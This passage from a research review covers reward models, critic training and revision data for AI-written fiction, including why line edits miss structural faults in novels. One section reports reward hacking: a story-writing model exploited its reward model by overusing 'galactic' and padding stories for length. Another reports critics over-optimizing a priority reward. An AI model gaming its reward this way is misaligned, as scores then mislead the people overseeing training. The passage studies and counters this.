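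The paper's headline comparison, of 81.8% accuracy with 52.7%, overstates the benefit of reasoning. The higher figure is the result of the best generative reward model, one that writes out its reasoning before choosing, on the English pairs alone. The lower one is the average of four standard models over both languages. The three generative models average 64.6% over both languages, so the like-for-like advantage is about 12 points instead of 29. (The English results of two standard models match in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error and makes the lower figure uncertain too.)

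| Generative reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, based on Qwen2.5 7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1, based on DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1, based on DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |

All three judges belong to the same family, yet the two of the same size differ by 25 points in English, so writing out reasons isn't enough to make a good judge. It also didn't help general language models with no special training as judges. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, reached 48.1% in English, while Doubao 1.5 Pro, which doesn't, reached 68.7%.

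*Rewarding Creativity* compares the two kinds of reward model more carefully, using versions of the same base models. Professional screenwriters compared over 4,000 pairs of story continuations, given the characters, the plot so far and an outline of what should come next. They recorded only which continuation was better, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the reasons. The researchers kept its reasoning only if it picked the screenwriter's choice in both orders, which left about 1,400 examples.

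After fine-tuning on these, the reward model was trained further with reinforcement learning on the remaining human judgments and on pairs labelled by several language models. It received +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, whatever reasons it gave. On 500 new pairs, the 32-billion-parameter version matched screenwriters' choices 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size and 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

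The researchers trained two otherwise identical models to write stories, one with each kind of reward, and human evaluators preferred the one trained with the generative reward 62.7% of the time. That model received only +1 if its story beat another from the same group and −1 if it lost. It never received the rich, multi-dimensional feedback that the researchers credit, and a more accurate choice of winner is enough to explain the result.

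This also bears on Ye and Benton's comparison, because the reasons came from Gemini and still helped a great deal. A judge can evidently benefit from writing an assessment without learning from the expert's own words. But when Fein and colleagues used machine-written rationales with LitBench, their reward model became less accurate. The results may differ because *Rewarding Creativity* went on to train its reward model on whether its reasoning led to the right choice. LitBench may also be large enough for a standard reward model to learn readers' preferences without any reasons, while reasons may help more when there are only a few thousand expert judgments.

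A scalar model can also do well when the criteria are explicit. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained one to judge how many of the requirements in a writing request a text had met. It ranked texts more accurately than a critic model of similar size, with a rank correlation of 0.95 against 0.81. However, the researchers made both the training pairs and the test by deleting requirements from requests, and a story can meet a requirement such as a word limit without being good.

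### Writing new penalties during training

Written criticism can also correct a reward model that is already in use. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write stories for LitBench's prompts, using the reward model that Fein and colleagues had fitted to readers' votes. The story model over-optimized this reward, which kept rising while scores on a separate benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing, peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8 by the end of 200 steps. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

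In their method, Dynalize, another language model looks for such habits while training continues. Every five steps, it reads 32 recent stories, two for each of 16 prompts, with their rewards. It looks for faults in the stories that scored above average for their prompt, because training is about to make these more common. If it finds the same fault under at least two prompts, it can write a penalty with a short description. A smaller model then checks every new story against the current list, and the reward becomes

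$$r_t(x,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\sum_{j\in B_t}h_j(x,y),$$

where B_t is the list at step t and h_j is 1 if the story shows fault j and 0 otherwise. With λ at 0.5, each fault costs half a point, enough to lower a story's predicted chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to 38%. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled stories shows its fault.

The run produced 15 penalties for stories, including these:

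| Added at step | Penalty | What the story does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Circular pseudo-profound dialogue | Characters exchange dramatic lines that contradict or repeat each other |
| 40 | Overblown cosmic-scale power creep | The stakes grow far beyond the prompt, as with a sheep whose existence holds a continent together |
| 50 | Sentimental epilogue over-extension | Several paragraphs after the ending restate its theme |
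| 95 | Antagonist or skeptic immediate conversion | An opponent gives up a lifelong position after one short speech |
| 135 | Climactic twist reveals hidden heroism | A stranger explains that the hero's guilty act secretly saved many lives |

Several of these concern the plot or ending of a whole story, which no LAMP category covers. Others describe stories of more than 2,000 words padded with repeated confrontations and time-skips. The writing model had learned to gain reward by writing longer stories, even though LitBench's training pairs were balanced for length.

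With the penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, so over-optimization was weaker but still present. The average reward-model score over the later part of training was 10.93 with the penalties and 12.19 without them. Taken literally, that difference implies that readers would prefer the stories from training without penalties 78% of the time, but those stories scored lower on the benchmark.

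Baldo and colleagues also tested whether better training data would fix the reward model. In their other task, counselling conversations, they added about 15,000 pairs that each set a clean reply against one with a known fault. The retrained reward model was over-optimized again, mostly through different faults. Ye and Benton's scalar model similarly recovered with each update and then failed again. Both results suggest that a scalar reward needs repeated correction throughout training.

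The evidence that the stories improved depends on one language model, GLM 5.2, which both wrote the penalties and scored the benchmark. The trained model may therefore have learned to avoid what GLM 5.2 scores low. For counselling, the researchers repeated the evaluation with two other models as judges and got similar results, but they report no such check for stories and no evaluation by human readers.

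Penalties can also be too broad. For example, one added at step 175 of the run applies to official documents and system logs inserted into a story, so it would count against a novel told through case files. Baldo and colleagues accept that a habit can be harmless in one text and a fault only when most texts share it. But the model that applies the penalties is given one story at a time, so it can't distinguish a device the writing model overuses from one that suits the story.

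## What makes a critique of a story useful

Every method that trains on critiques depends on how good the critiques are. ILF, for example, gains nothing from a critique if the reviser would have made the same changes without it. Professional editors could write informative critiques, but editors are scarce, and a training run may need thousands of critiques. Researchers have therefore tested language models as critics and begun to train them for the job.

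### Planted faults

In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) damaged stories so that they would know at least one fault in each. They started with 326 very short stories, including everyday scenes and fables, and made three damaged versions of each by translating the story into German and back ten times, swapping two neighbouring sentences, or deleting a sentence at random.

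The researchers then used eight models released between 2022 and 2024 to generate feedback on all 1,304 versions. The models came from the Bloomz, Gemma 2, Gemini 1.5 and GPT families, with GPT-4 among the strongest. The researchers tried four prompts. In two, they asked for a bulleted list, and one of these prompts included a checklist of possible faults. In the other two, they asked for a single sentence, either on the most important problem or on "one problem" that the model had to find. Every prompt included an instruction to reply that the text was perfect if it had no problems.

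Sixty-four fluent English speakers, trained for the task, judged 1,920 pieces of feedback that models had written on stories. Three people judged each piece. Judges wrote their own feedback on the story before reading the model's, then answered questions about the model's feedback. The researchers converted the answers to scores from 0 to 1. The table shows averages over all eight models.

| Version of the story | Suggestions address real weaknesses | Feedback would fix the biggest problem | Feedback matches the planted fault |
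|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 0.49 | – |
| Translated back and forth | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Two sentences swapped | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| One sentence deleted | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The models usually gave sensible advice about the particular story but often missed its main fault. Even GPT-4 scored 0.94 for being specific and 0.83 for addressing real weaknesses, but 0.76 for finding the biggest problem and 0.59 for finding the planted fault. Garbled wording was the easiest damage to detect. Swapped and missing sentences, which are small structural faults, were harder.

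The scores for the biggest problem can mislead in two ways. Feedback got a zero both when it missed the problem and when the judge saw no big problem to fix, which probably explains part of the low score for undamaged stories. Feedback also got full marks for one good suggestion, however many trivial ones surrounded it, which favours long lists. Feedback from the list prompt with a checklist scored 0.72, while feedback from the prompt to find the one problem scored 0.44. Evidently, a model that has to choose a single fault often chooses the wrong one.

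Models were also poor at identifying which stories deserved praise. A quarter of the stories were undamaged, so if a model called stories perfect at random, about 25% of those it chose would be undamaged. For GPT-4, the figure was 40%. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best result, 52%, but it called only 7% of stories perfect. Across all models, stories with a missing sentence were called perfect almost as often as the originals (21% against 23%). However, the human judges hardly agreed on which stories were already good enough, so there may be no consistent standard for a model to learn.

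In their own feedback, the judges commented more on grammar and coherence than the models did, and more often found nothing wrong. The models' feedback more often suggested additions, cuts and changes of style, and some of it criticized talking animals as unrealistic.

### Three criteria and one reward

In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth turned these human judgments into a reward for training critics. They call feedback constructive if it meets three criteria:

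- **Priority:** it addresses the story's most critical fault.
- **Specificity:** it fits this story and would not apply to others.
- **Actionability:** carrying out its suggestions would improve the story.

For each criterion, they trained a separate reward model on the 1,920 judged pieces of feedback. Like WQRM's smaller version, each is a ModernBERT-Large encoder with a regression head. It reads a story s and feedback f and predicts the human score. The predictions correlated with people's scores at 0.87 for specificity, 0.65 for actionability and only 0.54 for priority. The total reward is the plain average:

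$$R(s,f)=\frac{r_{\text{priority}}(s,f)+r_{\text{specificity}}(s,f)+r_{\text{actionability}}(s,f)}{3}.$$

A fable from the test set shows which critiques score well on this average. A bat falls to the ground, and a lynx catches him. She refuses to spare him because she is the enemy of all birds. Later the bat falls again, and another lynx, the enemy of all mice, catches him. He tells her he is a bird, and so escapes "once again". The story never explains how he escaped the first time. The critiques below are invented, and their scores are based on the questions the human judges answered.

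| Critique | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The story needs more detail and deeper characters." | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| "The bat falls to the ground twice. Try 'tumbled' the second time." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "We don't see the bat escape the first lynx. Let him tell her he is a mouse." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A model revising from the vague critique would probably add description of the bat's fur or his fear without fixing the gap in the plot. A writing model trained on that revision would learn to write longer fables, and a model trained to predict the critique would learn to write a comment that doesn't depend on reading the story.

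The comment about "tumbled" would teach a learner to vary its verbs, which is a small lesson and perhaps a bad one, since fables often repeat a phrase to show that an event is happening again. The last critique would lead to one new sentence that makes the fable work, because the bat is then a mouse to one lynx and a bird to the other. A learner could infer from this that a trick needs a set-up, but it would need many such examples to learn more than how to fix this fable.

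The trivial critique gets two thirds of the maximum reward. This is above the average for these three critiques (0.61), so training on this group would make the trivial critique more likely. Multiplying each critique's three scores would give zero to any critique that missed the main fault, but it would also make the reward depend heavily on the least accurate reward model.

One of the tested models instead criticized the lynx in this fable for contradicting itself about its prey, mistaking two lynxes for one. The comment is specific and concerns the plot, but following it would ruin the story. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has no separate check that feedback is true to the text. They also left out the question of whether praise was appropriate, so the reward doesn't directly address the models' trouble with praise.

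### Training the critics

The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as critics. Each model wrote eight pieces of feedback per story, and reinforcement learning favoured those with above-average reward. Training used Rashkin and colleagues' stories and two other collections, whose stories average about 300 and 735 words.

A panel of three larger models compared the feedback in pairs and mostly ranked the trained critics above the untrained ones. The exception was Llama with the simpler prompt, which ranked lower after training on all three collections. Five people with experience in writing or editing then rated 600 pieces of feedback from 1 to 5.

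| Critic | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on all three criteria | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on actionability alone | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

Training helped, but the lead over Gemini, a fast general model from 2025, overstates how much. Untrained Gemma 2 already led Gemini by 0.36 points overall, which is most of the lead of the critic trained on all three criteria.

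The results for priority look like over-optimization. Averaged over the three collections, training on all three criteria raised the priority reward from 0.67 to 0.87, but the human rating of priority rose by only 0.01. Training on actionability alone raised the priority reward less, to 0.83, but raised the human rating more. The panel ranked a critic trained on priority alone below the untrained model on two of the three collections.

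Stahl and colleagues conclude that actionability matters most, and that feedback seems less constructive when it identifies a critical fault without suggesting how to fix it. Actionability was also the best predictor of the overall score in the human ratings. But the weak priority reward may instead be a flawed measure of something important, in which case critics need better training data on priority. The low correlation between specificity and the overall score is also hard to interpret, because nearly all the Gemma feedback was specific.

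### Testing a critique by revising with it

Nobody revised a story with the feedback in either study. The actionability reward comes from asking people whether the feedback addressed weaknesses in the story. In the later human evaluation, raters judged whether it gave the author a clear next step. A critique can do either without leading to a better story. Stahl and colleagues scored the feedback itself because this requires no record of revisions and no simulated writer.

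The alternative is to score a critique by its results. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, had a model write five revisions after each critique. A judge model compared each revision y_j with the original answer y_0, giving 1 if it preferred the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The critique's reward was its utility,

$$\text{CU}(c)=\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}\text{PS}(y_j,y_0),$$

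where PS is the judge's verdict, averaged over both orders of presentation. A trivial critique can't earn two thirds of this reward for being specific and correct. It scores well only if the judge prefers the revisions.

Training on this reward raised the average utility of a critic built on Llama 2 7B from 70.8% to 81.1%. Training the same critic to write critiques that a judge model preferred on reading them raised it only to 72.3%, so a critique that looks good does not necessarily help. Before training, the five small critics in the study (7 to 13 billion parameters) helped little, if at all. Their utilities ranged from 64% to 76%, compared with 73% when models revised their answers without a separate critic. The much larger Llama 3 70B reached 82% without this training.

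The five tasks included dialogue, summaries and code but no stories. The method would also be less reliable for fiction, because it depends entirely on the judge's choice between two versions. *Closing the Loop* (2024) applies the same principle to student essays, using a model trained to imitate how students revise. A direct test for stories would have one model revise them using feedback from trained and untrained critics, then ask readers to compare the revisions without knowing which critic's feedback was used.

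Whether a critique is actionable also depends on who is revising. For *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten university writing tutors, who avoid giving students ready-made text so that students learn to revise for themselves. One tutor never offers more than four consecutive words. A language model revising from a critique may need more help than would be good for a student, because models asked for missing detail tend to supply more generalities.

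### When the critic shares the learner's taste

If a model critic and the judge share a bias, training on the critiques can raise scores without improving the stories. Suppose the critiques favor endings that explain their moral. The learner then writes such endings, and the judge scores them higher, though readers may find the stories worse. Ye and Benton's prompts describe the model that writes the critiques as an "expert grader", but a learner trained on those critiques acquires the model's preferences whether or not they are sound.

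There is good evidence that models' taste in stories differs from people's. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared stories by models that reason before writing with stories by models that don't. They favoured the reasoning models in 58% of their votes on individual qualities, while five versions of a model judge favoured them in 87% to 99% of decisive comparisons. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model judge disagreed with human raters by strongly favouring machine-written stories over human ones, although neither knew who had written the texts.

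A critic model from another developer may still share the biases of the model it critiques. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that models share a preference for machine-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. Other studies do find favouritism within model families, and *Preference Leakage* (2025) shows that judges favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge. A stronger critic may not help either, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities grow. In *LLM Review* (2026), models criticize one another's story drafts but never see the revised versions, which is meant to keep the stories from converging. This can preserve variety, but all the criticism still comes from models.

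The best reply to the objection is that people can decide which critiques are good even when a model writes them. Stahl and colleagues trained their critics with rewards fitted to human judgments, and those rewards correlated somewhat better with the new human ratings of overall quality than the panel of models did (0.43 against 0.38). The judgments took a median of only 82 seconds per example.

Human judgments are a weaker safeguard when the stories change, though. The judge in the study of psychological depth agreed well with people on an earlier set of stories but diverged from them on stories by newer models. Stahl and colleagues based their rewards on judgments of stories averaging 62 words, most of them artificially damaged, and then used those rewards in training on stories more than ten times as long.

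It also matters whose judgments are used. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds that a group of mostly expert readers gives more weight to how a story develops its themes than other readers do. A critic fitted to the general public's judgments could therefore overlook what an editor would consider most important. Editors could rate critiques, which for a short story should take less time than writing them. For a novel, they would still have to read the whole book to know whether a critique had found its main fault.

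## Why paragraph edits do not record structural faults

Many structural faults lie in the relation between two distant passages, each of which may be fine on its own, so an editor has to read the whole book to find them. LAMP's edits can't record such a relation because each one replaces a single span with another. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on text revision, defines an edit in much the same way, as inserting, deleting or substituting one expression. At LAMP's average of 205 words per passage, a 90,000-word novel contains about 439 passages, which form roughly 96,000 pairs. Someone who edits the passages one at a time doesn't compare any of these pairs.

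LAMP also excluded structure by design. Each draft was a complete answer to a request, so it could not conflict with an earlier or later chapter. Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted people to guide structure and flow while models handled smaller details. They acknowledge that paragraph editing may miss structural or thematic problems that appear only in longer pieces.

### A secret told too early

Suppose the author of a novel wants to shock the reader in chapter 20, when Anna confesses to her brother that she burned down their family's boathouse. But the narrator has already revealed this in chapter 3, as Anna watches the firemen after the fire: "She had set the fire herself."

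That sentence is short, plain and specific. An editor who saw only this paragraph would leave it alone, and might even have written it. If the draft had read "Something unspoken hung in the smoky air", one of LAMP's writers would probably have replaced it with a fact, as one did in changing "unsaid words" to a secret about a boyfriend. Here that edit would improve the line but create the structural fault. A reward model trained on the pair would learn to score the version that spoils chapter 20 higher.

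Deleting the six words may not be enough. If the chapters in between follow Anna's thoughts, the author must also rewrite any passage in which she remembers the matches. The author could instead keep the early disclosure and rewrite chapter 20 so that the suspense comes from not knowing how the brother will react. Readers often enjoy knowing more than a character does, so the disclosure is a fault only because chapter 20 relies on surprise.

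The table shows what four kinds of feedback would record about this fault.

| Signal | What it would contain | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Span edit | Chapter 3: delete "She had set the fire herself." | Any mention of chapter 20 |
| Comparison of two full drafts | The second draft is better | Which of the many changes made it better |
| Rating of the whole book | 5 out of 10 | The fault and both of its locations |
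| Sentence in an editor's letter | "We know from chapter 3 that Anna set the fire, so her confession in chapter 20 falls flat. Could we find out when her brother does?" | The changes needed in the chapters between |

The span edit is misleading even if the editor has read the whole novel. Of LAMP's seven labels, redundant exposition fits it best, and a model could conclude from this that narrators should avoid plain statements of fact. The sentence from the letter identifies one pair of passages among 96,000, which can convey up to 16.6 bits. The comparison conveys at most 1 bit and the rating at most 3.3. The sentence also gives the reason, which applies to other novels with a late revelation.

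### One judgment for 90,000 words

A learner that has only a rating must work out which part of the book earned it, a problem known as credit assignment. A simple model shows how length makes this harder. Suppose a novel's quality is the sum of the qualities of its n passages, which vary independently with standard deviation s. Whole novels then vary with standard deviation s√n. Now compare the average rating of m novels that have a certain fault with that of m novels that don't, where the fault lowers the quality of one passage by s. For the difference to equal two standard errors, we need

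$$s = 2s\sqrt{\frac{2n}{m}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = 8n.$$

For single paragraphs, eight in each group are enough. For novels of 439 passages, each group needs about 3,500.

This calculation is too pessimistic for serious structural faults, since a failed climax can spoil a whole book. If the fault lowers a book's quality by one standard deviation, eight novels in each group are again enough. But the calculation assumes the learner tests for a single fault chosen in advance. Suppose it instead tests 96,000 yes-or-no features, one for each pair of positions in the book, and each occurs at random in half of all novels. With eight good novels and eight bad ones, the chance that a given feature occurs in all the bad ones and none of the good ones is 1 in 65,536. On average, one or two meaningless features would therefore predict the ratings perfectly.

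### When scenes move

Edit pairs make credit assignment easier because the two versions are nearly identical, but structural revision removes this advantage. Suppose Anna's author moves the boathouse scene from chapter 3 to after the confession and rewrites it as a flashback from the brother's point of view. Few of the original sentences remain. A word-by-word comparison would show one scene deleted and another inserted 17 chapters later, but not that they are the same scene.

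Researchers usually build revision datasets by dividing both versions of a text into units, matching the units, and marking the differences within each matched pair. Lan and colleagues report that methods based on matching strings often miss moved text, and that errors in the early steps carry through to the labels. Methods that compare meanings handle paraphrase better, but in a novel with several scenes about the same fire, they might match the wrong scenes.

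Some datasets also divide long texts before recording edits. *Learning to Model Editing Processes* (2022), which studies the revision histories of Wikipedia articles, splits any article of more than 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) into subsections and treats each as a separate article. A passage that moves between two subsections would then look like an unrelated deletion and insertion.

Even with perfect matching, a reader's preference for the new draft would also apply to every other change the author made between drafts, including any that made the book worse.

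### What a novel would cost at LAMP's rates

LAMP's editing rate was 25 paragraphs, or about 5,125 words, in three hours for $100. At that rate, editing a 90,000-word novel would take about 53 hours and cost $1,760. With 7.6 edits per paragraph, the work would produce about 3,300 line edits, none with a structural label.

The cost per book is modest, but each book supplies very few judgments of structure. The drafts of LAMP's 1,057 edited paragraphs total about 217,000 words, so the same amount of reading would cover only 2.4 novels.

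Structural editors don't correct every sentence, so LAMP's rate is only a rough guide to their work. If an editor needed one 40-hour week to read a novel and write a letter about it, they could finish at most about 50 novels a year. Ye and Benton's smaller runs used roughly 7,500 expert gradings of short stories. At that rate, 150 editors would need a full year to grade the same number of novels.

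Letters would reduce the number of novels needed, because one letter can discuss several faults. If each letter contained ten points, an editor would need to work on 750 novels to produce 7,500 points, which would take 15 years. Ten points about one book would be less varied than ten points about ten different books, but a model would still learn far more from them than from one rating.

### How writers revise structure

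Writers regularly make structural edits, which paragraph data leave out. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 22 fiction writers and playwrights, who had an average of 9.5 years' experience, and analysed five years of discussions about tools on a Reddit forum for writers. They found that writers make these edits after finishing a first draft, usually to fix problems with plot, pacing, character, setting or theme. Reordering scenes can also add suspense, and some writers find a better way to express an idea only at this stage.

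The respondents mostly relied on other people to revise their work. One wanted an easier way to move entire chapters within Google Docs, and another printed the manuscript to see it afresh. Writers can move large blocks of text in programs such as Scrivener, but only if they have already divided the text into sections. The sample is small and mostly young, and the answers are self-reported. They still show that structural revision often starts with rereading the whole draft, which a paragraph editor never sees.

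In their 2025 survey of 67 research papers on creative writing tools, Zhao and colleagues found none that supported structural revision. A second search turned up only work from the late 1980s on hypertext, in which the writer can rearrange linked pieces of text. This finding concerns writing software, so it doesn't rule out training data collected for other purposes.

Some structural choices never appear as changes between drafts. Bekius and Van Hulle discuss an early note for Ian McEwan's novel *Atonement*, in which a girl named Briony makes a false accusation. When he wrote the note, McEwan hadn't decided who would narrate the story, and he considered having Briony kill herself out of shame. In the published novel, she lives into old age and turns out to be its author. If McEwan dropped the suicide before drafting it, a dataset of complete drafts would not record that he had considered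 it.

### What the available revision data contain

There appears to be no public dataset of structural revisions to fiction, and none that pairs editors' letters with the drafts before and after them. The main datasets that Lan and colleagues list come from Wikipedia, academic papers, student essays and news. Their list includes only datasets with labelled edits, and they warn that it may be missing some, particularly in languages other than English. They call for models that connect sentence edits to larger goals such as restructuring and narrative flow.

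The closest match to an editor's letter and its results is the dataset of 314 revised scientific papers in *Re3* (2024). It includes 560 requests taken from peer reviews and 413 links between reviewers' comments and the revisions that addressed them. It also labels edits to sentences, paragraphs and sections, and connects summaries of the revisions to the individual edits. A similar record for Anna's novel would link the editor's comment about chapter 20 to the cut in chapter 3 and to every altered passage between them. Collecting such records would require authors and publishers to release private letters and unfinished drafts.

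Structural changes are easier to collect for news. *NewsEdits* (Spangher and May, 2021) contains 4.6 million versions of 1.28 million articles and identifies several kinds of structural edit between versions. But it includes only published versions, so changes made before publication are missing. Changes made after publication may reflect new events rather than a judgment that the old structure was poor.

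The best records of how fiction is drafted come from keystroke logging, in which software captures everything a writer types or deletes. *Entering stories* (2025), a doctoral thesis, uses this method to study eleven Dutch and Flemish fiction writers. *Invented on paper but born digital* (Bekius, 2019) combines keystroke logs with traditional sources to trace how Gie Bogaert wrote his novel *Roosevelt*. Such logs could show how an author makes a structural change through hundreds of small operations. But eleven writers are too few to train a general reward model, and keystrokes alone don't show why a writer made a change.

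Language models can also write substitutes for editorial letters. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) prompts a model to act as an experienced fiction editor and requires it to cite particular scenes, name strengths to preserve and set priorities for revision. But the model judges one aspect of craft at a time, whereas an editor has to decide whether the pacing or the plot should change first.

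*Mechanical Novel* (2016) shows how researchers could record structural revision directly. Crowd workers wrote a story in six scenes, criticized it and chose a goal for the next version. They then selected which scenes to revise and described how each should change to meet that goal. This links all the affected scenes to the reason for the revision, even though workers edited only one scene per task. For Anna's novel, the goal would be to hide the cause of the fire until chapter 20, with separate instructions for chapter 3 and each chapter that reveals her guilt.

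### What could carry over from paragraphs

Some lessons from line edits do apply to whole books. Anna's confession is redundant exposition because the reader already knows by chapter 20 who set the fire. A model that had learned from LAMP not to repeat what readers know, and could read the entire book at once, might notice the problem.

It might also choose the wrong repair. Within a paragraph, editors usually fix a repetition by cutting the second mention, which here would remove the climax. A structural editor would more likely cut the first. The principle of cutting repetition also applies to a whole book, but choosing what to cut requires knowing which passage matters more to the book.

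*StoryScope* (2026) gives some support to the idea that similar faults occur in single paragraphs and in whole stories. It compares the narrative choices, rather than the style, of stories by people and by language models, and finds that the machine stories over-explain their themes. A reward for cutting redundant exposition could plausibly reduce this. The machine stories also tend to have tidy, single-track plots, with fewer flashbacks and other departures from chronological order. None of LAMP's categories covers these habits, so a model could stop using clichés and still plot its stories this way.

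Lack of specificity is another fault that occurs at every scale, from a vague phrase in a sentence to a vague motive in a chapter. But in a novel, any fact added to fix this has to agree with the rest of the book. LAMP's writers could freely invent a boyfriend or a dead mother because their paragraphs were not part of a longer work.

WQRM's results on complete short stories are only weak evidence of transfer, because none of those tests isolates a structural fault. Researchers could isolate one by taking stories that depend on a late revelation, adding a well-written sentence that gives it away early, and checking whether WQRM's score falls.

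### Editing outlines instead of manuscripts

Researchers could also collect edits on outlines or chapter summaries. At LAMP's rate, a 2,000-word outline, with 100 words for each of 20 chapters, would take an editor about 70 minutes and cost $39. The $1,760 needed to line-edit one novel would pay for edits to 45 outlines. Structural decisions probably take longer than replacing clichés, but even at a fifth of the speed an editor could finish an outline in a day.

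An outline also turns many structural edits into line edits. To delay Anna's secret, the editor deletes "we learn that she set the fire" from the summary of chapter 3 and leaves the other 19 summaries almost unchanged. The two versions of the outline match closely, and a model can read both in full. Suitable outlines are easy to find, since about 87% of the writers in Zhao and colleagues' questionnaire made a plan before their first draft.

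The main weakness of an outline is that it may omit the fault. The sentence about the fire is only six words long in a chapter of roughly 4,500, and someone summarizing chapter 3 could easily leave it out. An outline also can't show whether a hint is too obvious or a scene drags. Improving the outline helps only if the improvement is still there once someone writes the book.

In *Improving Pacing in Long-Form Story Planning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested that last point for pacing, although without human edits. They wanted to stop outlines from rushing through a major event in one line and then describing a minor one in detail. They trained a small model to judge which of two descriptions was more concrete, using ChatGPT's summaries of Project Gutenberg books. The two summaries in each training pair covered similar topics at similar length. When one condensed a chapter and the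 other a paragraph, they treated the chapter summary as the vaguer one.

Their system builds an outline by repeatedly expanding its vaguest item into smaller events and rejecting new events that aren't concrete enough. The comparison system expanded every item to the same depth. People judged the new system's pacing more consistent in 61.5% of comparisons of short outlines and 65.0% of comparisons of long ones. When ChatGPT turned the short outlines into stories, people still preferred the new system's pacing in 57.2% of comparisons. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to the stories, but the judges read excerpts of about 1,000 tokens from stories that often exceeded 5,000 words, which is too little to assess pacing across a whole story.

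The concreteness model was a poor guide to what readers found wrong. It was 90% accurate on new pairs of summaries, but only about 55% accurate at identifying outline items that people had marked as too vague and about 54% accurate at identifying those marked as too detailed. It had learned how condensed a description was, which is related to pacing but isn't the same as what readers complained about.

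Uniform pacing isn't always desirable. Wang and colleagues note that writers may narrate major events in detail and pass quickly over the rest. A character's confession might deserve ten pages and the following winter one sentence. Editors' changes to outlines could provide examples of such choices, but this experiment can't show whether a model would learn from them.

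## Critiques and rewards tried on long stories and books

Span edits miss structure, so training a model to judge novels requires another source of judgments. The largest so far is readers' reviews. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories*, Yang and Jin (2025) collected 340,000 Goodreads reviews of 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025. The novels average 121,000 tokens, or about 90,000 words, the same length as Anna's novel. Yang and Jin used the reviews to train a judge model but did not train a writing model.

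### What readers comment on

Goodreads reviews are often disorganized, so the researchers had a language model rewrite each one as comments on separate aspects of the book, followed by an overall assessment and the reader's rating from 1 to 5. They discarded a rewritten review if it shared less than 40% of its words with the original. Readers mentioned more than 1,000 aspects, which the researchers grouped under eight headings. Five concern the book itself: plot and structure, characters, writing and language, world-building and setting, and themes. The other three concern the reader's response: emotional impact, enjoyment, and whether the book met expectations.

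Yang and Jin had models score 150 test books on each aspect and compared these scores with the books' average ratings to find out which aspects matter most. They conclude that, of a book's qualities, plot and characters influence ratings most, and writing and world-building least. They suggest that most of the novels are similar in writing and world-building.

That explanation is plausible for published books, which have usually been line edited, but it doesn't mean that wording matters little in a draft. The method also can't distinguish an aspect that readers care little about from one that the models judge badly. For the model that agreed best with readers, the correlation with ratings was 0.27 for plot and 0.24 for writing, a difference well within the margin of error for 150 books.

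### Getting a novel into a judge

Many of the novels were too long for the models to read at once, so Yang and Jin compared several ways of dividing the work. The table shows how well the models' overall scores agreed with readers' ratings.

| Method | What the model reads | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book | The full text, for books that fit | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| Chapter average | Each chapter, with a summary of earlier ones | 0.152 | 0.151 |
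| Running update | Each chapter, with a summary and the evaluation so far | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Summary | A plot summary, character analysis and excerpts | 0.134 | 0.144 |

The measure is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of books that the model and the readers rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.152 means the model agrees with readers on about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With 150 books, the tau from random guessing would have a standard error of about 0.055, so the order of the last three methods is uncertain. All the models date from 2024, so the poor result for reading a whole book at once may no longer hold.

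Scoring each chapter and averaging the results lets the model read every sentence, but it dilutes the effect of structural faults. If the climax of a 40-chapter novel scores 1 instead of 4, the book's average falls by only 0.075. In Anna's novel, a model judging chapter 3 would have no basis for marking down the sentence about the fire. It might detect the problem in chapter 20, if the summary of earlier chapters mentions who set the fire, but only chapter 20 would lose points.

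The running update could in principle correct an earlier judgment that a later chapter shows to be wrong, but inconsistencies built up over the updates, and the weaker models had trouble following the extra instructions.

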